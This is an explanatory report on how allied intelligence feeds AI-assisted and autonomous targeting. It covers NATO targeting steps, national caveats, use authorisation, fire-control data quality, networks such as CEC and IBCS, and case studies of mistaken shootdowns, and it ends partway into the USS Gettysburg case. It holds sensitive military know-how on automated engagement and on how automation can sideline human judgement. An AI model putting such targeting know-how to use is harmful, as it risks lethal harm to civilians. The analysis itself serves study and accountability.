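# Allied Intelligence in Autonomous and AI-Assisted Targeting: Caveats, Rules of Engagement and Authorisation to Strike

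## How does one state's intelligence reach another state's weapon?

In intelligence sharing, one government gives another information it has collected, such as satellite images or intercepted radio signals. In wartime, much of this information serves situational awareness, which means knowing what is where and what it is doing, without deciding to strike any of it. The same information can also help the partner pick a target and hit it. Armed forces call the process that leads from information to a strike "targeting". British doctrine defines it as "the command process that identifies, selects and prioritises targets". Targeting starts long before anyone fires and continues after the weapon has landed.

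*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes how common software platforms now do much of the work of large staffs who used to move data between separate systems. One such platform is the Maven Smart System, which the United States and NATO both use. The volume of strikes has also grown. By some reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of their campaign against Iran in February 2026, and one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. According to the paper, a network that links any sensor to any weapon is still more of a vision than a working system, but parts of it exist.

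### An invented case

State B is at war. State A is not fighting but shares satellite intelligence with B, and both follow NATO's procedures. A's satellite photographs a vehicle under trees at the edge of a town, and an analyst in A judges it to be a missile launcher. A sends B the image with a time, a position and a note that B may use the sighting for situational awareness but must ask A before using it for a strike.

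B's software combines the sighting with a radio intercept and video from one of B's own drones, and nominates the vehicle as a target. The vehicle is about 150 metres from a clinic. An officer approves the attack. The software proposes an artillery battery, the officer's staff assign it, and the battery fires.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides this process into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A common shorter version omits "exploit", which means taking advantage of any opportunity the strike creates. In the find step, someone notices a vehicle, for example, and decides that it deserves more attention. In the fix step, staff identify it and determine its position. Weapons that fly to a set of coordinates need an especially precise measurement of that position. NATO cannot make this measurement itself and depends on member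 states for it, so national data enters at this step by design.

During tracking, B keeps the vehicle under watch, learns how civilians move around the site, and maintains what NATO calls positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the thing in view is a valid military objective. The next step in targeting is itself called "target". In this step, staff estimate the harm to civilians, check the rules, make sure the strike will not endanger their own forces, and match a weapon to the vehicle. This step also includes final approval. The battery then engages the vehicle, and B assesses the damage and decides whether to fire again.

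All of this is dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or are found too late for the normal planning process. It usually covers the current 24 hours. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about and have checked, often days or weeks ahead. Suppose A had instead spent a month helping B study a command bunker. A's analysts might have written part of the file on it, since NATO doctrine lets partners develop targets and assess damage as well as report sightings. A board would have validated the bunker as a target, specialists would have worked out which weapon suited it, and a commander would have put it on a prioritised list before anyone planned the mission. B would have had plenty of time to ask A about the note on the image, whereas with the launcher it may have only minutes.

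### Where people decide, and where software could

The table shows the launcher at each of the six common steps. Most of the software functions in the right-hand column are described by Tollast and colleagues and by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Some are in use and others are planned. The automatic release of A's image was added for the invented case.

| Step | What a person decides now | What software could do instead |
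|---|---|---|
| Find | A's analyst judges that the shape is a launcher; another official in A lets B see it; B's watch officer takes it up | Flag the shape, release the image to B under a standing rule, and open a target file |
| Fix | Staff confirm the identity and the coordinates | Send a drone to look, and calculate the position |
| Track | An operator keeps a sensor on the vehicle | Follow it and raise an alert when it moves |
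| Target | An officer approves the strike and a weapon | Rank the target and propose a weapon, or apply an approval given in advance |
| Engage | The battery's crew fires | Pass the coordinates to a weapon that fires on receiving them |
| Assess | An analyst judges the damage; a commander decides on a second strike | Compare images and nominate the vehicle again |

There is pressure to move work into the right-hand column. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, argues that full digitisation and AI could raise the alliance's targeting capacity more than ten-fold without more human targeteers. If that happened and people still made the same decisions, they would have about a tenth of the time for each target. Tollast and colleagues are more doubtful about the gain in speed. An enemy can broadcast false signals, and direction-finding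 gets less accurate over distance, so in populated areas someone will usually want to see the target before firing. They also describe a fully automatic version, in which a satellite detects something and a drone goes to look, then sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved. If the satellite belonged to an ally, this would be the A-to-B case with every person removed. The UK plans to use allied as well as British data in its Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors and weapons across its forces.

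A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or options to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Neither needs AI in the modern sense. Some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that armed forces have used rule-based support tools for decades, for example to detect objects in the sky for air defence.

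*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), SIPRI's comparison of the two kinds of system, uses a simplified targeting cycle with four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision support systems can be used in all four, although their use for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

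Autonomous weapons and support systems also differ in what the user decides. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target in advance, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that type. The user of a support system decides about a specific target at the time. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, it therefore attacks the bus unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

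Blanchard and Bruun do not think the distinction holds up well in practice. Their main example is the American Patriot air defence system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. But a commander can decide to change a setting and put the same equipment in "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator.

The line between a support system and an autonomous weapon can also blur without any change to the settings. An operator who has too little time, or trusts the machine too much, may approve whatever appears on the screen. Blanchard and Bruun describe a support system used this way as a de facto autonomous weapon. They mention Israel's Gospel system, which reportedly recommends targets in rapid cycles while a human formally authorises each strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it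 implies that the software strengthens human judgement, and the software sometimes appears to weaken that judgement. In some experimental programmes, the support software also connects to a fire-control system and cues the weapon automatically.

Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification has to depend on how a force configures and commands the system in a particular use. That seems right, but it means the classification can change after A has agreed to share intelligence. A may have agreed to send images to a force whose officers review every nomination. If B later switches to automatic engagement, A's images still arrive as before, and A may have no way of noticing the change.

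### The limits on the officer's decision

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher works within several sets of limits, and different people set them.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, quotes the US definition, which describes them as directives on the "circumstances and limitations" under which forces will start or continue combat. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves them. In the UK, according to Tollast and colleagues, they work alongside a Targeting and Effects Directive, which defines who or what counts as a target and who may take which decisions. Targeting guidance of this kind is often stricter than the law of armed conflict for political reasons, but it can never be looser.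 B's rules might allow artillery fire at launchers in general but require a senior officer's agreement to fire this close to a town.

A national caveat is a limit that one state places on what its forces, bases or data may be used for in a joint operation. Sõnaveeb, an Estonian language portal, gives a narrower NATO definition, which covers any national restriction that keeps NATO commanders from using the forces or civilian elements at their disposal fully in line with the approved plan. If A let B's aircraft fly from a base on A's soil but barred strike missions from it, that would be a national caveat. In NATO operations, a national representative can invoke such caveats and veto that nation's part in a particular activity. NATO also calls intelligence "caveated" when it carries a label restricting who may handle it. Later sections call this kind of label, such as the one on A's image,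 a release marking to distinguish it from a national caveat.

A no-strike list names places and objects that must not be attacked, because international law protects them or because governments have decided to spare them for policy reasons. The clinic would be on it. Protection can lapse, and allies disagree about when, so two allies could share a list and differ on whether an entry is still protected. Under the NATO text, a hospital that the enemy also uses as a command post keeps its protected status for as long as it still treats patients. The United States entered a formal reservation to that passage. It holds that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that military use removes the protected status even if the protected function continues.

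The restricted target list, unlike the no-strike list, contains only valid military targets, but it sets conditions on attacking them. B might restrict attacks on a bridge near the launcher because its own troops will need to cross it next week. Each entry must state the restriction, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

Target engagement authority is a particular commander's power to approve an attack. Commanders can delegate it if their own orders allow, and its limits depend on factors such as the type of target, the weapon and the expected harm to civilians. An officer with authority over launchers in open country might have to send this one up the chain of command because of the clinic. In NATO, the chain can run as far as the Supreme Allied Commander Europe and then the Council. Tollast and colleagues expect a large war to push the authority down to mid-level and even junior commanders.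 British ministers and senior officials got used to close involvement during years of counter-terrorism operations, but they could not keep that up with hundreds of strikes a day.

### Two permissions

The previous part concerns whether B's officer may attack this vehicle. An engagement authorisation is permission to attack from someone with the authority to give it. It can cover a single target or a defined class of targets, and an autonomous weapon relies on the second form.

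A's note on the image also bears on whether B may use A's intelligence for a strike at all. Only A can give that permission, which is called a use authorisation. It is separate from B's own approval to strike, and either can exist without the other. A might agree to the use while B's own rules forbid the strike. Or B's officer might approve a strike that follows all of B's rules and leaves the clinic unharmed, but still breaks the promise to A.

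NATO's targeting doctrine places the engagement authorisation in the "target" step and specifies who holds it. It does not place the use authorisation in any of the steps from "find" to "assess". The doctrine requires staff to classify and label target intelligence correctly from the outset and to distribute it only to cleared people who need it, but these rules concern who may see the material. A state can also run its own review of targets it considers sensitive. The national veto over "targeting-related activities" is perhaps broad enough to cover the supply of intelligence, though the doctrine discusses it mainly in connection with states that provide the weapons. A would probably have to settle the use authorisation separately, through an agreement with B or a condition written on the image itself.

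That condition helps only if the officer knows about it. After B's software has merged A's sighting with the intercept and the drone video, the screen may show one symbol on a map and one set of coordinates. The officer can check the rules of engagement and see that the clinic is on the no-strike list. But unless the software has recorded where the first sighting came from, the officer has no reason to ask A.

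## What separates a shared picture from data that can guide a weapon?

The symbol on the officer's screen is a track, a system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. It may look the same whether the latest sighting behind it is half a second old or twenty minutes old. Either sighting is recent enough to show which part of the front has launchers, but the older one is often too old to guide a strike on a particular launcher.

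Fire-control-quality data is accurate, fresh and continuous enough to aim or guide a particular weapon. *Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young, 2005), a conference paper from the defence company Northrop Grumman, defines it similarly for air targets, as data accurate enough and updated often enough to support the launch decision, the guidance calculations and control of the engagement. Neither definition sets a limit in metres or seconds, because the required accuracy and update rate depend on the weapon. A missile with a sensor in its nose can be fired using a less accurate target position than an unguided shell needs.

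### A moving vehicle and a building

Suppose the launcher drives away at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. A sensor has measured its position to within 10 metres, and B has a weapon that works if it lands within 20 metres of the target. (All figures in this example are invented.) The table shows the sensor error plus the distance the target could have covered since the measurement.

| Target | Age of report | Possible movement | Sensor error | Greatest distance from reported point | Within 20 metres? |
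|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle | 20 seconds | 300 m | 10 m | 310 m | No |
| Moving vehicle | 0.5 seconds | 7.5 m | 10 m | 17.5 m | Yes |
| Building | 20 seconds | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m | Yes |
| Building | 1 week | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m | Yes |

On a 1:50,000 map, 300 metres is 6 millimetres, so the 20-second-old report is fine for a map. It is useless for a shot at the moving vehicle but good enough for a shot at a building. If A sent its images a few hours late to keep its partners from striking with them, the delay would protect vehicles that keep moving, but not a bunker, or the launcher if it stays parked under its trees.

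If the report also gives speed and direction, software can do better than the table by predicting where the vehicle is now. If the speed is off by 1 metre a second and the direction by 5 degrees, after 20 seconds the prediction will be off by 20 metres along the vehicle's path and about 26 metres sideways. Combined with the sensor error, this gives a typical miss of about 34 metres if the errors are independent. That is far less than 310 metres but still too much for B's weapon, and it only holds if the driver keeps the same speed and direction. If the driver brakes just after the measurement and stops within 40 metres, the prediction will be off by at least 260 metres.

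The table also leaves out the weapon's flight time. While a shell is in the air for 30 seconds, the vehicle can travel another 450 metres. Against a moving target, B will usually need a fire-control loop, a repeating cycle in which a system measures the target's position, computes an aim, releases or steers a weapon and corrects it. One fresh report isn't enough to keep that loop running. If reports arrive half a second old but only every 12 seconds, the latest is 12.5 seconds old just before the next one arrives, and the vehicle may have moved 187.5 metres.

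Some errors don't appear in a sensor's own estimate of its accuracy. If A's clock is two seconds ahead of B's, B will misplace the moving vehicle by 30 metres. If A's radar points a tenth of a degree away from where its operators think it points, it will misplace an object 60 kilometres away by about 105 metres. Partners need a common time and a common map reference before either can aim with the other's coordinates.

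Continuity, which means keeping a track on the same vehicle, is separate from accuracy. If the launcher passes behind a warehouse and two similar vehicles come out on the other side, the software may attach the old track to the wrong one and give a very accurate position for it.

A precise position also doesn't establish what the object is. Grant (2002), who had managed a laboratory's work on one of the most precise tracking networks of the time, wrote in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* that its users still had to infer the identity of many threatening aircraft from the fact that they weren't known friends and were flying suspiciously. Grant expected identification to improve with radars that could measure an aircraft's main structural parts from several angles. Likewise, in B's case, measuring the supposed launcher's position to the nearest centimetre would not rule out that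 it was a mobile crane.

### Sharing tracks and sharing measurements

Link 16 is a radio data link that the United States, NATO and other allies use to exchange tracks and other data. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guidebook for users of its equipment, describes the purpose of Link 16 as the exchange of "near-real-time tactical data". Units take turns to transmit, in 128 time slots a second. A ship or aircraft can do its own tracking and send the result as a message with fixed fields. These include latitude, longitude, course, speed, identity and a grade for track quality, according to a presentation on testing Link 16 from the American defence industry association NDIA. The receiver gets the sender's conclusion about where the object is, without the radar measurements that led to it.

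Taking turns also limits how often a unit can refresh each track. If 64 units shared the slots equally, each would have two a second. A unit reporting 40 tracks, one per slot, would then refresh each track every 20 seconds. Real networks divide the slots unevenly and can pack more into each one, so this example illustrates the limit but does not estimate Link 16's update rate. But on any link that many units share, there is a tradeoff between the number of tracks and how often each is refreshed.

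The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares measurements instead. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by staff of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, explains how. Each ship sends out its radars' unfiltered measurements of an object's range, bearing and elevation and, where available, its speed towards or away from the radar. The other ships convert these into their own coordinates. The software compares local and remote measurements to keep the sensors aligned, a process engineers call "gridlock". It then combines the measurements into one composite track, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. Every ship runs the same calculation on the same data, so they all get the same picture. Atomic clocks in the equipment keep the ships synchronised to within microseconds.

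This is meant to let a ship treat remote data as its own. Measurements from 30 or 40 miles away have to arrive about as quickly and reliably as those from a computer a few feet from the weapon. If one ship's radar loses an aircraft, the track continues on the other ships' measurements, whereas a ship working alone would have to extend the track along its last known course. According to the Johns Hopkins article, CEC's network was several orders of magnitude more capable than ordinary tactical data links in capacity, update rate and most other respects. CEC's own developers made that comparison three decades ago, and Link 16 equipment has gone through new generations since, so the size of the gap may have changed.

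Tests of CEC have had mixed results. Grant reports that the Navy's testers found the ship version effective and suitable in 2001. *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, from the 2024 financial year report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says that there was too little data to judge newer versions for three kinds of ship. In a December 2023 test, a supporting unit's equipment failed, and the testers couldn't evaluate how well CEC distributed its data, one of their main aims.

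The US Army's counterpart is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). It connects Patriot radars and launchers with Sentinel surveillance radars in one fire-control network, so a launcher no longer depends on the radar that came with it. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, describes the principle as "any sensor, best weapon". Like CEC, IBCS combines data from many sensors into a single air picture, which soldiers in operations centres use to direct both the sensors and the engagements.

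*IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that soldiers using IBCS intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles in October 2025. Outsiders can't tell how well IBCS performs in general. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the office put its evaluation in a classified report in March 2023, and the Army was still correcting deficiencies the following year.

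Allies have begun to join both networks. The Australian destroyer HMAS Hobart tested CEC with the US Navy, and Japan launched its first destroyer with the system in 2018, according to SLDinfo's *Building Out the US and Allied Aegis Integrated Defense Capability* (2019). Poland is the first ally to field IBCS. A sponsored article in Breaking Defense (2025) also describes a bridge that lets IBCS and CEC exchange fire-control data.

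CEC and IBCS are mainly air and missile defence systems, so they are imperfect guides to the launcher case. Their designers had to deal with civilian airliners and with clutter from coasts and mountains, but a radar can track most aircraft continuously. B's launcher can disappear behind a building, and it shares the road with civilian traffic.

### Firing on someone else's data

Engineers distinguish several ways of using another unit's data in an engagement. In cueing, the local unit uses the remote data to work out where to look. A unit that launches on remote data fires before its own sensor has found the target, but the sensor must find it afterwards to guide the missile. A unit that engages on remote data can rely on another unit's measurements for the whole engagement. The table follows Young's definitions and adds remote fire, in which the decision to launch is also made elsewhere.

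| Arrangement | What the remote data supports | What the firing unit's own sensor must do | Who decides to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | The search for the target | Find and track the target, and supply the data for the shot | Firing unit |
| Launch on remote | The launch | Pick up the target after launch and support guidance | Firing unit |
| Engage on remote | The launch and the guidance | Possibly nothing | Firing unit |
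| Remote fire | The launch, and often the guidance | Possibly nothing | Remote unit |

Such arrangements are useful partly because an aircraft's radar can detect low-flying cruise missiles that are beyond the horizon for a ship's radar. *Mountain Top* (1997), another article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory, describes a concept in which networked aircraft provide surveillance and fire-control radar for ships and land units.

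CEC made the first engagements of this kind in June 1994, near Puerto Rico. The cruiser USS Anzio fired at a drone using radar data from another cruiser, USS Cape St. George. The testers had put Anzio in a non-reporting mode so that it had to rely on the other ship. As soon as Anzio ordered the engagement, Cape St. George's radar began updating its track of the drone more often. That first drone flew at high altitude and was a fairly easy target. In harder trials, against sea-skimming drones and heavy jamming, the missiles still almost always got close enough to destroy their targets.

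More recent tests have extended the idea to ballistic missiles. In December 2018, a land-based version of the Navy's Aegis system in Hawaii launched an interceptor at a missile that an aircraft had released thousands of miles away. The launching site never had radar contact with the target, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Missile Defense Becoming Frontline DDG Mission*. The software used in the test was also planned for Aegis sites in Poland and Romania.

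Cape St. George's radar adjusted to the needs of another ship's missile, rather than only passing on data it already had. The Johns Hopkins article describes remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to the operators. If the two ships had belonged to different states, one state's radar could have helped to guide the other's missile without the radar ship's crew making any new decision. Defense News reported that this prospect was already controversial in Japan in 2015.

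Except in remote fire, the unit that launches the weapon still decides whether to fire. A could therefore supply every measurement B's missile needs without approving an attack. A's only chance to refuse might come earlier, when it decides whether to connect its sensor to B's network and on what terms.

Cueing creates a different difficulty. It needs far less precision than the other arrangements, so A can contribute to a strike with data that no weapon could use. If A's satellite report is ten minutes old and accurate to half a kilometre, B can't aim with it, but B can send a drone to the area to get fresh coordinates. All the data sent to the battery will then be B's own, although B wouldn't have looked there without A's report.

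### The same data on a screen or in a weapon

States can't easily separate data for situational awareness from data for fire control, because a single stream often serves both. According to DOT&E, CEC works with a ship's combat system to display tracks and to provide track data that the system can use for an engagement. The U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) gives both purposes in one sentence: "high quality situational awareness and integrated fire control capability".

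In the 1994 trials, the same data went to receivers that could use it in different ways. During exercises off Virginia, the ships tracked a test ballistic missile together. They also sent the CEC picture to separate displays at an Army Patriot unit and a Marine Corps radar unit, to simulate what a full connection could do. CEC was connected directly to the ships' combat systems, but at the Patriot unit it only fed a screen. The data was already good enough for Patriot to fire on, but engineers would first have had to build and approve a connection to its weapon system.

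Williams describes a similar choice in IBCS. In earlier tests, the Army prototyped a link between air defence and long-range offensive weapons. When a radar detects an enemy missile launch, the system calculates where the missile came from and sends that position to offensive and defensive systems for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". The automated and human options use the same position. Williams works for the office that manages IBCS, so the article is good evidence of what the Army wants but weaker evidence of what units can do today.

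*Joint Operations*, a fictional story written to promote IBCS, takes the idea further. An aircraft that collects enemy radar signals passes its data to IBCS, which then orders F-35 fighters to strike an enemy warship. The story treats the intelligence aircraft's data as one more input to the network. It also says that IBCS can send its picture back to allied countries once they have a connection.

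Data quality still limits what B can do with the data. No setting will let B hit a moving vehicle using a single position that is 20 seconds old, unless the weapon can find the vehicle itself. Within that limit, the use depends on what B has connected and how B has configured it. A could deliberately lower the limit by rounding positions to the nearest kilometre or leaving out speed and direction. These changes would have the advantage of carrying over to every copy B makes. But they would also make the data worse for legitimate purposes, such as keeping B's own troops away from the launcher, and would not prevent cueing.

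To control how B uses precise data, A needs to know which systems receive the messages, what those systems can do automatically, and who can change the settings. Inspecting the messages alone does not give A enough information.

### When software replaces the reader

Automatic ingestion means that software takes in a report and acts on it without a person reading it first. This can be an improvement, because people are slow, mistype coordinates and are poor at combining many measurements of different accuracy, a task CEC's software performs constantly. The Johns Hopkins article found that CEC's automation reduced the workload of existing operators. An error in metres is also easy to express as a number, so it can pass between machines without much loss. Most of the difficulty is in passing on other kinds of doubt. The argument that follows is based on how such systems work, not on tests with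 intelligence reports.

A's analyst might have attached this note to the image: "Probably a missile launcher, though from this angle it could be a mobile crane." A human reader in B would know to follow up, for example by asking for a picture from another angle. B's software may have a field for the type of vehicle but none for the reason to doubt it. If the software records only "missile launcher", the next person or program receives the identification without the doubt. A's request that B ask before using the sighting for a strike can be lost in the same way.

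A more careful design would keep the doubt as a number. Someone then has to decide that "probably" means, say, 0.7, and set the score at which the software nominates a target. The vehicle would go on the list if that threshold were 0.65, but not if it were 0.75. Whoever chose the threshold may have done so months earlier, without knowing about this vehicle or the clinic 150 metres away. Even accurate scores leave many errors when the software nominates many targets. If it nominated 200 vehicles that each had a 0.7 chance of being a launcher, about 60 would be something else.

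CEC had a version of this from the start. One designated ship can set the identification rules for the whole network, based on an object's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its response to electronic friend-or-foe signals. In the 1994 firings, most tracks on the display were labelled "unknown assumed friendly" and the target drone was labelled "unknown assumed enemy". A person who sees "assumed" can ask what the assumption rests on, but a weapon system needs a rule for whether "assumed enemy" is enough to fire.

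Shared rules also limit what agreement between ships can confirm. If five ships show the same aircraft as hostile because they all applied the same rules to the same measurements, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one ship's identification would be.

Copies of a single report can mislead in the same way. Suppose that one in five vehicles of this size in the area is a launcher, and that a sighting like A's is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it isn't. The sighting then raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent. Three independent sightings would raise it to 94 per cent. But B may receive A's sighting once directly, once in a summary from another ally, and once as a track on a data link. Software that counts these as three sightings will calculate 94 per cent when the correct figure is still 50. It will also underestimate the error in the vehicle's position.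 Averaging three independent measurements with a typical error of 10 metres reduces the error to about 6, but averaging three copies of one measurement leaves it at 10.

CEC reduces this danger inside its own network, because its software combines the original measurements and an operator can call up which sensors contributed to a track. A finished track or an intelligence summary gives B less of this information. In 2002, Grant called it a major technical hurdle to bring lower-quality sensors and links into the network without corrupting the composite track and the identification. Even good sensors cause problems in large numbers. According to the Johns Hopkins article, a rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, and CEC's designers added processing to filter them. If each of 20 ships produced one false track an hour and shared it, every ship would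 have 20 an hour to deal with.

The last weak point is that a correction may not reach everyone who has the original report. Ten minutes after sending the image, A's analyst gets a better one and sees that the vehicle is a crane. A's correction reaches the inbox that received the original. By then B's software may have merged the sighting into a track, a liaison officer may have passed it to another ally, and the artillery battery may have the coordinates on its own terminal. A person who remembered the first report could telephone the battery, but software can pass on the correction only if each copy refers to A's original report and the systems holding the copies accept a withdrawal.

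## What has gone wrong when shared tracks fed a weapon?

The best public evidence on how shared tracks contribute to mistaken strikes comes from air defence. Ships and missile batteries have used networked tracks for decades, and an inquiry usually follows when they shoot down the wrong aircraft. These accidents involved radar tracks shared within one navy or coalition, not satellite images sent by an ally. They are therefore good evidence of how crews and software treat a track once they have it, but weaker evidence about intelligence from outside.

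In most of these cases, identification friend or foe (IFF) either failed or misled the crew. An IFF set sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Some modes are only for military aircraft, and civilian airliners use another. A valid encrypted answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

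### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai. In its seven minutes in the air it climbed normally, stayed inside its airway and transmitted its civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), established this largely from the ship's own data tapes. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, collected accurate data on the aircraft throughout.

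The track's identity was wrong almost from the start. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. An operator on Vincennes queried the new track and got a brief reply in a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. But the operator had set the IFF equipment to query the area around the airfield, and that setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply never came again, but the crew still changed the track's label from "unidentified assumed hostile" to F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and a sailor checked the timetable but missed the entry. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), lists a dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure among the reasons for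 the mistake.

The data link may have added a second error. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the airliner, and each ship's system had given it a different track number. In Cox's account, Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks and kept 4131, the number from Sides. It then reassigned Vincennes's original number, 4474, to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards a carrier. When Captain William Rogers of Vincennes asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was still climbing.

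This explanation isn't settled. Fogarty's executive summary gives the airliner the number 4131 from its first detection and doesn't mention a change. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, thought stress best explained the reports of a descent. A crew member who was already sure an F-14 was attacking might have rejected readings that didn't fit. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the swapped numbers as one possible cause of the confusion. Both explanations could be right, since one answer about the wrong aircraft might have started a belief that stress then sustained.

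Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before deciding to fire, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats. The admiral commanding the task force agreed that Vincennes could fire at 20 nautical miles if warnings failed, but he knew the contact only as the F-14 that Vincennes had reported. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions expected from a fighter. He then received reports that the aircraft was descending, and decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first one.

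The large screens in front of Captain Rogers could not show altitude in real time. His air-warfare adviser had a console that could, but did not look at it. "I reacted to people", the adviser told investigators. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. Their agreement may therefore have added no more evidence than extra copies of a single intelligence report would.

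The reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and sent the adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a correct altitude would probably not have changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Secretary of Defense had the letter of censure withdrawn. According to Cox, some other captains at the scene blamed Rogers's aggressive handling of the ship, which had followed the boats into Iranian waters.

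On Crowe's account, better data might not have prevented the shot. If he was right, the default label mattered more than any reading on the screen, because it left the crew to prove that the aircraft was harmless.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate Sides, correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. He had received the F-14 label but also watched the contact on his own ship's radar. It climbed steadily, gave off no fighter emissions and didn't react when Sides pointed a missile radar at it, though a military pilot with a warning receiver probably would have. In the words of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the track "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Carlson assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, could see more, so he did not pass on his assessment.

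### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's own radar was following a real aircraft, and no other unit had sent it a false track. But the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery crew, who had about a minute to decide, queried the track, got no answer and fired.

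The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors identified by the Royal Air Force board. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. Training had taught the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

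The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew therefore had no reason to use the procedures for flying home with a broken transponder. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, which might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

The battery also lacked the wider picture of the airspace, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working transponder.

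American and British officials stressed different causes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder and says that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament the same. But the board also listed the rules as a cause, because they were not robust enough to keep a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and attacked in self-defence. The British account seems more useful because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the same criteria and rules would still have applied to the next aircraft whose transponder failed unnoticed.

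Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile, so neither the Tornado's transponder nor the criteria for anti-radiation missiles can explain the loss. The usual account is that the missile track was false and the launchers were in automatic mode, so a missile launched as soon as the crew made them ready. If so, whoever ordered the launchers made ready triggered the launch without deciding to attack this aircraft. This account is less certain than the one for the Tornado, where the board set out its evidence for each factor.

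### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier group.

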